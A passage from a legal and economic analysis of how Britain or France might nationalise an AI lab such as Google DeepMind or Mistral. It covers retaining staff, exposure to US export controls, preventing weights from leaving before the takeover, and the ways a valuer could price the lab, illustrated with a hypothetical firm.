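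Data licences are the easiest item to lose by accident. Suppose a newspaper publisher has licensed its archive to Larkwell's American parent "and its affiliates". When the state takes Larkwell's shares, Larkwell stops being an affiliate and loses the right to use the archive, although nobody has ended the contract. The continuity duty would have to make the parent keep supplying the data, and the publisher would have to allow it.

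Customer contracts secure less income than their face value. The law can stop customers from using the nationalisation as a reason to end a contract, but many software customers can cancel at short notice without giving a reason, and the law cannot make customers renew.

### Google DeepMind without Google

The accounts of DeepMind Technologies, the main British company, show that it has no staff, data centres or chips of its own. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designs called TPUs.

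If Parliament took only this company's shares, the state would get whatever rights the company holds in DeepMind's research and the money other Alphabet companies owe it. The company's only customer is the rest of the Alphabet group. The continuity duties in the steel bill required former group companies to sell services to the nationalised business, but not to buy anything from it. Under similar duties, Alphabet could stop ordering research the day after the takeover. The state would then have to pay the researchers itself, at about £1 billion a year based on 2024 costs, assuming it could employ them.

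A wider law could also nationalise the British companies that employ the researchers, and Google's data centres in Britain. Google opened one at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025, partly to support services such as Search and Maps, so seizing it could disrupt those services. The data centre might also have too few suitable chips to train a large model.

Ministers might do better with the weights of a finished model. Engineers can usually adapt a model to run on another company's chips, and Google already publishes smaller models, called Gemma, that run on Nvidia chips. A state that got one complete copy of Gemini, the software to run it and a few dozen engineers who understood it could probably keep it working for public services. Developing the next version would be much harder, because that depends on Google's data centres and on colleagues in California.

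The state would get a copy of Google's model weights only if one was stored in Britain or an Alphabet company in Britain had the power to retrieve one. Google does not publish where it stores its weights. Ministers would need to find out before choosing the method of transfer, and they could not ask Google directly without revealing their interest.

### Mistral as an independent lab

Mistral develops its models for itself rather than under contract for a parent company. If France took Mistral's shares by law, the state would therefore probably also acquire the model weights, the code, and the contracts with researchers and customers.

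Mistral has published the weights of several of its models under licences that let anyone use and change them, so France could use those models without a takeover. Nationalisation would not expand those rights or remove them from others. The state would be paying mainly for the unpublished models, the training methods and the team.

Some of Mistral's physical infrastructure is its own. It announced plans for a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips in June 2025, and another project in Sweden in February 2026. A share transfer would leave the company's contracts for both in place. But if Mistral rents the buildings or buys chips with borrowed money, its agreements may let landlords and lenders terminate when ownership changes. French law could override those termination rights in contracts it governs, but it might not apply to contracts under Swedish or American law.

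Nationalisation would also change who wants to deal with Mistral. It sells itself to European customers as an alternative to American suppliers, but a German bank that wanted to depend less on foreign governments might not want to depend on the French state either. Investors such as ASML and Samsung could become less willing to share technical information once they had lost their shares, and compensating them would not oblige them to keep sharing it.

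### Staff can leave

British courts have long resisted letting workers be transferred like equipment. In *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940), a court order had transferred a mining company's business to another company. The new company took legal action against a miner called Nokes for missing work, but the House of Lords held that he had never become its employee. Lord Atkin described the right to choose one's employer as the main difference between "a servant and a serf".

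Parliament has since allowed employment contracts to move with a business, and the steel bill did this too. In Browne Jacobson's *British Steel nationalisation plans legal comment*, the lawyer Peter Ware said nationalisation would need rules on pensions and protections for transferred staff equivalent to those in the 2006 regulations. Under those regulations, a worker can object to the transfer, which ends the contract, usually without redundancy pay. In a share transfer the employer stays the same, so staff have no change of employer to object to, but they can still resign.

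The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 stops courts from ordering an employee to work. Parliament could change that Act, but Article 4 of the Convention prohibits forced labour. Its exceptions include military service and work required during emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community. During the Second World War, Britain chose some conscripts by ballot to work in coal mines. In October 2022, French officials ordered some striking workers back to an ExxonMobil fuel depot in Normandy.

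These exceptions could help a government keep a few engineers at work for a few days to shut down a dangerous model safely, but they would not support years of compulsory research. Compulsion would also work badly because a manager is less likely to notice a researcher holding back good ideas than a miner failing to dig coal.

The best evidence of how quickly a lab can lose its staff comes from OpenAI. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within a week. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. DeepMind's researchers would be in a similar position, since Alphabet could offer them their old work in Zurich or California, or in a new London office unless the law prevented it. Contract terms that delay a move to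 a competitor might hold some of them back for a few months, but they would not be working for the state during that time.

Money would persuade some to stay. In UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments*, Conservative peers proposed barring ministers from reducing steelworkers' pension rights. AI researchers would worry more about shares. Alphabet pays many staff partly in shares that they receive over several years, and those who leave the group normally lose the shares they have not yet received. A nationalised company could promise cash instead, but ministers would have to defend paying public employees far more than the prime minister. French start-ups would have a similar problem, because many use tax-favoured share options that are available only to companies partly owned by individuals.

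### Chips, models and money from abroad

The United States has shown that it can cut allies off from AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

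The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. If the Commerce Department sent Google a similar order after a British takeover, Google's engineers could not lawfully share a new Gemini model with former colleagues in London. The continuity duty in clause 4 would then require something that American law prohibited. The state could fine Google under a British Act for failing to comply, but it would still not have the model.

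Restrictions on chips would take longer to hurt, because the lab could keep serving its existing models on the chips already in data centres. But a lab that could not buy newer chips would fall behind within a year or two. France would have the same problem if it nationalised Mistral, which relies on Nvidia. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for advanced AI.

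They conclude that most countries can control how they run AI models and what data they use, but cannot train new models as fast as the leaders. Britain and France start with more researchers than most of those countries, but a nationalised lab would probably be in the same position once it had lost its private investors.

The cost of training the most advanced models grows by an estimated factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a lab that spends £500 million on a training run today would need £4 billion to £21 billion for an equivalent run in three years. Parliament might want to limit such funding. In the debate on the steel bill, Lord Sharpe and Lord Hunt proposed limiting financial help to £2.5 billion until August 2029, and to £1 million per employee over any five years. Under those limits, a lab with 1,000 staff could receive at most £1 billion over five years, which might pay for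 one or two large training runs.

A government that wanted to slow AI development could accept this decline, but one that wanted a national competitor to the American labs would have to win support every year for the spending needed to prevent it.

### What could leave before vesting

Weights are the easiest asset to remove. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 37 minutes. Jingye had two months between the steel bill's introduction and the transfer, so a lab with the same notice would have far more time than it needed to send a copy abroad.

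A lab can lose its people and rights almost as easily. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American lab Inflection, including two of its founders. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection kept its shares, its name and its weights. If Larkwell's parent made a similar deal a week before vesting, the state would take over a company that had already lost most of its value. The parent could also delete the original weights, or publish them, which would leave the state's copy worth little.

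The government cannot prevent this through secrecy if it starts with a bill, because Parliament debates in public. To act without notice, ministers would need a general law already in force, like the Banking Act. Parliament would do best to pass such a law in a calm period, when labs had no particular reason to move. Some labs might still respond by keeping their best models elsewhere.

With a law in place, ministers could transfer a lab overnight, as they did with British Steel. Besides control of the building, the new managers would need the administrator passwords at once, and would have to shut out anyone who could log in from abroad. A single employee who refused to give up an encryption key could delay them for days, so an AI Act would need to make withholding a key a criminal offence.

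A backdated law can recover some of what left a lab before the state took it over. The steel bill let ministers change other laws with retrospective effect, as UK Parliament's list of amendments shows. An Act nationalising an AI lab could cancel any licence the lab granted after the government announced its plans. It could not make people forget what they had learned, or guarantee that every copy of a file had been deleted. Article 7 of the Convention also prevents a state from punishing someone for an act that was not a crime at the time, so an engineer who lawfully copied the weights before the Act passed could not be imprisoned under it for doing so.

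An order against disposal is more useful because it applies before anything leaves. Marshall and colleagues note that the 2025 Act gave ministers a power of this kind over steelmakers, and the bill for that Act, UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill*, also had a clause on injunctions. But a lab that sends a copy of its weights to California still has the original, so it has arguably not disposed of anything, and an AI law would need wording that also covers copying.

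> Clause 5. For 60 days after ministers give notice, nobody may copy, export, license, publish or delete the weights without their consent, except to keep serving existing customers from existing data centres.

A lab copies its weights whenever it adds a server, so without the exception the clause could shut down the lab's service. But an employee could use the exception to disguise an unauthorised copy as a routine one, so officials would need access to the lab's records of where the weights went. The clause also comes too late for copies already abroad, which are likely to be common at an international company like Google.

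Ministers may already have part of this power. The Export Control Act 2002 lets them require licences for sending certain technology abroad, including electronically, for reasons such as national security. They could try to add model weights to the list of controlled technology without a new Act, although a court would have to decide whether weights fit the 2002 Act's definition of technology. France can add national controls under the EU's rules on exports with both civilian and military uses, and did so for quantum computers in 2024. Those controls apply mainly to exports from the EU, so they would not normally stop Mistral from sending weights to its planned data centre in Sweden.

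## How the price of an AI lab would be set

Most of an AI lab's value lies in what it might earn years from now, so its price would depend heavily on the rules the nationalising law sets for the valuer. The same lab could cost the state several billion pounds under some rules and nothing under others.

A valuer pricing a listed company can start from its share price. Mistral isn't listed, so the best evidence is what investors paid in September 2026. That price valued the company at €21.3 billion, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). This includes the €3 billion they invested, so the company was worth €18.3 billion before the investment.

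Even €18.3 billion may be too high. Valuations like this multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. But late investors in start-ups often buy preference shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if someone buys the company cheaply. Founders and staff usually hold ordinary shares, which lack this protection and are worth less. France could ask for a discount for this reason. It would struggle to argue that private investors had overpaid out of enthusiasm, because the European Commission's own fund helped lead the round, as Stanciuc reports.

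Profits and book assets are less useful. Valuers used a multiple of profit for the British shipbuilders, but they could not do so for a lab that spends more on its next model than it earns from the last one. A lab's accounts may also leave out its models, as DeepMind's do.

### A subsidiary with one customer

DeepMind Technologies, the main British company behind Google DeepMind, makes a profit, but the amount depends on what other Alphabet companies agree to pay it. According to its accounts, profit after tax rose from £113 million in 2023 to £174 million in 2024, although turnover fell by £202 million. Its fees include a margin over its costs, which they exceeded by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. Tax rules require such fees to resemble what unrelated companies would charge, but this still leaves the group a range of fees to choose from.

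At ten times its 2024 profit, the company would be worth about £1.7 billion. But a buyer would pay that only if it expected Alphabet to keep ordering research from the company after it no longer owned it. Without those orders, the company would have little beyond its net assets of £556 million, and it would rely on other Alphabet companies to pay the £459 million they owed it.

Alphabet would argue that it had lost far more than either figure, because the research supports products across the whole group. British law allows claims for this kind of loss in the compulsory purchase of land, where an owner who loses part of a site can also claim for the damage to the rest. But under the shipbuilding and Northern Rock laws, compensation was based only on the value of the shares. A similar law for AI would exclude Alphabet's wider loss, and Alphabet would probably make that exclusion the main argument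 in its human-rights claim.

The 2024 figures are also getting old. The company had until the end of September 2026 to file its accounts for 2025, and even those would not cover more recent changes. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google was moving its AI leadership to California and that some London staff were leaving. The company's dealings with outsiders offer little help in setting a price, since it paid its suppliers only about £15 million in the first half of 2026, according to its filing on payment times (*Published reports* (2026)).

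### Three ways to price the same lab

Tarnbrook is an imaginary independent lab in Leeds with 100 million shares. It has revenue of £400 million a year and loses £600 million a year. Investors bought small numbers of its shares at £40 each 18 months before vesting, at £60 nine months before, and at £80 one month before, when nobody expected a takeover.

A law could use the average of past market values. The three prices average £60, so the state would pay £6 billion. This method is quick, but an average of so few sales is easy to manipulate. Suppose a friend of the founders buys £10 million of shares at £160 each. The friend overpays by about £5 million, but the average of the four sales rises to £85, so the state has to pay £8.5 billion. The law would need to exclude sales between connected people and give large sales more weight than small ones.

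Alternatively, an independent valuer could estimate what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of vesting. If all 100 million shares were worth £80 each, Tarnbrook would be worth £8 billion. But suppose the latest investors bought preference shares, and the valuer thinks an ordinary share is worth only £64. The 20 million preference shares would then be worth £1.6 billion and the 80 million ordinary shares £5.12 billion, a total of about £6.7 billion.

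The valuer could check this against the lab's prospects. Suppose there is a 20% chance that today's shares will be worth £60 billion in five years, a 30% chance that they will be worth £15 billion, and a 50% chance that they will be worth nothing. The average outcome is £16.5 billion. A buyer who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about £6.6 billion for that today. This is close to the first result, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If the chance of the best outcome were 25% and the chance of failure 45%, the buyer would pay about £7.8 billion, and no valuer could prove which estimate was right.

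Finally, the law could tell the valuer what to assume. Suppose a quarter of Tarnbrook's income comes from government contracts, and it trains its models on a public supercomputer for £200 million a year less than the commercial price. The valuer has to assume that the contracts and the cheaper computing have ended. If value falls in line with income, losing the contracts removes about £1.7 billion. Paying the commercial price for computing for five years removes another £0.6 billion, discounted at the same 20% return. That leaves a value of £4.4 billion.

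If the valuer also has to assume that Tarnbrook is in administration, nothing would be left for shareholders, because its cash, chips and models might raise £1.4 billion in a quick sale and it owes £1.5 billion.

| Rule in the law | Price of Tarnbrook |
|---|---|
| Earliest share sale only | £4.0 billion |
| Average of three sales | £6.0 billion |
| Independent valuer, open market | £6.7 billion |
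| The same, without public contracts or cheap computing | £4.4 billion |
| The same, and in administration | Nil |

### What an early date does to the price

If the law used only the earliest sale, shareholders would receive £40 for shares that had since doubled in price. Mistral's owners could face a smaller loss of the same kind. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) described the 2026 round as nearly doubling the September 2025 price, but the increase was about 56% after excluding the new investors' own cash. If France paid the 2025 price per share, the investors who put in €3 billion in September 2026 would get back roughly €1.9 billion.

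The European Court of Human Rights would not automatically reject compensation of half a lab's value. But it accepted an old reference date in *Lithgow* partly because the state had also taken the risk that the value would fall. A government that chose its date after the price had doubled could not easily rely on that reasoning. Britain would therefore run a serious risk of losing in Strasbourg if it paid half for a single solvent lab. It would have a better chance with a law that covered the whole industry and used a date announced in advance.

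The French Constitutional Council would almost certainly reject payment of half the value, since it requires a price close to the value on the day of transfer. The 1982 correction would not make an early valuation date acceptable, because it was for ordinary inflation and not for a company that doubles in value in 18 months. Adding 14% to Tarnbrook's earliest price gives less than £46 a share.

An early date can also hurt the taxpayer. If a competitor released a better model for free and Tarnbrook's shares fell from £80 to £20, a price fixed at £40 would be twice their value. In an EU country, the excess might count as unlawful aid to the sellers. A fairer rule would start from the share price on the last day before the public learned of the takeover and let the valuer adjust for later, unrelated events, such as the release of the competitor's model. This would take longer, and both sides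 would argue about which events counted.

### Public contracts, computing and permissions

Tarnbrook's discounted computing is the closest equivalent to Northern Rock's emergency loans. The argument that taxpayers should not pay shareholders for the taxpayers' own help would justify leaving future discounts out of the valuation. It would not justify valuing the lab as if the models it had already trained on the public machine did not exist. The lab met the conditions of the discount, perhaps by publishing some of its research, and its investors paid for the rest of the work. If the lab had paid the commercial price for the computing, there would be no public support to exclude from the valuation.

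Government contracts are harder to treat as support, because the government gets a service for its money. Ministers could argue that no supplier has a right to renewal. The owner would reply that other buyers would have paid for the prospect of renewal, and that the state will still need the service after the takeover but will no longer have to pay the supplier's profit. A compromise that counted the contracts only until they expire would give the owner very little. If Tarnbrook's contracts have two years left and make a profit of £30 million a year, it would add back less than £50 million of the £1.7 billion. The owner has the better argument, unless the government had been overpaying or had awarded the contracts to keep the lab in business.

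The most drastic assumption would be that the lab had lost its permission to operate. Britain does not license AI labs, but if it did, ministers could tell the valuer to ignore the licence, arguing that the state had granted it and could refuse to renew it. The same argument would let a state take a pub, an airline or a power station for almost nothing. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), a case about a restaurant that lost its licence to serve alcohol, the Strasbourg court treated the business interests that depended on the licence as possessions. The restaurant still lost the case, because the authorities had revoked the licence after finding problems in its accounts. Ministers with similar grounds for revoking a lab's licence could do so openly and let the lab challenge the decision.

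The assumption that the company is in administration would also be hard to defend. Tarnbrook needs new money, as Northern Rock did, but private investors have been providing it.

### Liability for harm

An ordinary buyer would deduct a lab's likely debts from the price. If copyright owners are suing Tarnbrook for £500 million and have a 40% chance of winning, a buyer might pay £200 million less. Ministers could model such a deduction on the steel Act's rule on environmental and safety liabilities (Westminster Brief).

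The risk of a future disaster is different from damage that already exists. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of Tarnbrook's models will cause £100 billion of damage, which is an expected cost to the public of £1 billion. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a buyer would deduct only about 1% of the price, or £67 million. A government might want to deduct the whole £1 billion, since the public would otherwise bear it. The comparison with polluted land gives this only limited support, because polluted land is already damaged and the law often already requires someone to clean it up. Tarnbrook would owe nothing until its model hurt somebody. Deducting the full amount would work like a tax on dangerous research that applied only to the company the state was taking.

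### Restricting a lab before buying it

Buyers also pay less when they expect new rules. If they see a 30% chance of a licensing law that would cost Tarnbrook a third of its value, the price should fall by about 10%. The state can fairly pay that lower price, as any other buyer would, if Parliament is considering the law for reasons other than lowering the price.

Suppose ministers ban Tarnbrook's best model and the lab's value drops from £6.7 billion to £2 billion. Six months later they nationalise the lab and lift the ban. If the state then paid £2 billion, its own ban would have saved it £4.7 billion. English land law has a rule against this. In *Pointe Gourde* (1947), the Privy Council held that compensation could not include an increase in value caused entirely by the scheme behind the purchase, and later law also excludes decreases that the scheme causes. The rule does not automatically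 apply to shares, but it shows how a British court might think about fairness. The French test leads to much the same result.

If the model really was dangerous and any owner would have had to withdraw it, £2 billion is the right price. A court would look at when ministers started planning the takeover, whether they restricted other labs with similar models, and whether they kept the ban after the takeover.

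Ministers controlled British Steel's plant for 15 months before nationalising it. In March 2026 a minister promised its owner, Jingye, a separate independent assessment of what compensation, "if any", was due once that control ended (Parallel Parliament's *Jingye Group* (2026)). Separate payment makes sense because a valuation on the day of transfer can miss losses during the period of control. Jingye says it made British Steel profitable within a year of buying it, and called the government's offer "virtually zero" (Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026)).

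### Whether a state could afford it

A price of £6.7 billion is about 0.5% of Britain's yearly public spending of roughly £1.4 trillion, but about a third of what the government spends on research. At €21.3 billion, Mistral would cost France around two-thirds of its yearly budget for universities and research. Either government could borrow the money and would own a company in return, though the company might lose value quickly.

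The state can also pay the owners in bonds. At an interest rate of 5%, bonds worth £6.7 billion would cost £335 million a year in interest until the state repaid them. Covering Tarnbrook's losses would cost another £600 million a year, which is more than the interest on the bonds.

Paying in bonds makes the purchase cheaper only if the bonds are worth less than their face value. If ten-year bonds paid 2% when the market rate was 5%, investors would pay about £77 for each £100 of face value, and Tarnbrook's owners would receive bonds worth £5.1 billion. Such bonds would very probably fail the French test of 1982.

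A government unsure of a lab's value could pay a lower sum at first and promise more if the lab did well. It would not have to guess the chance of a £60 billion success, but it would control whether the lab succeeded. If ministers halted the training of new models for safety reasons, the former owners would probably never receive the second payment.
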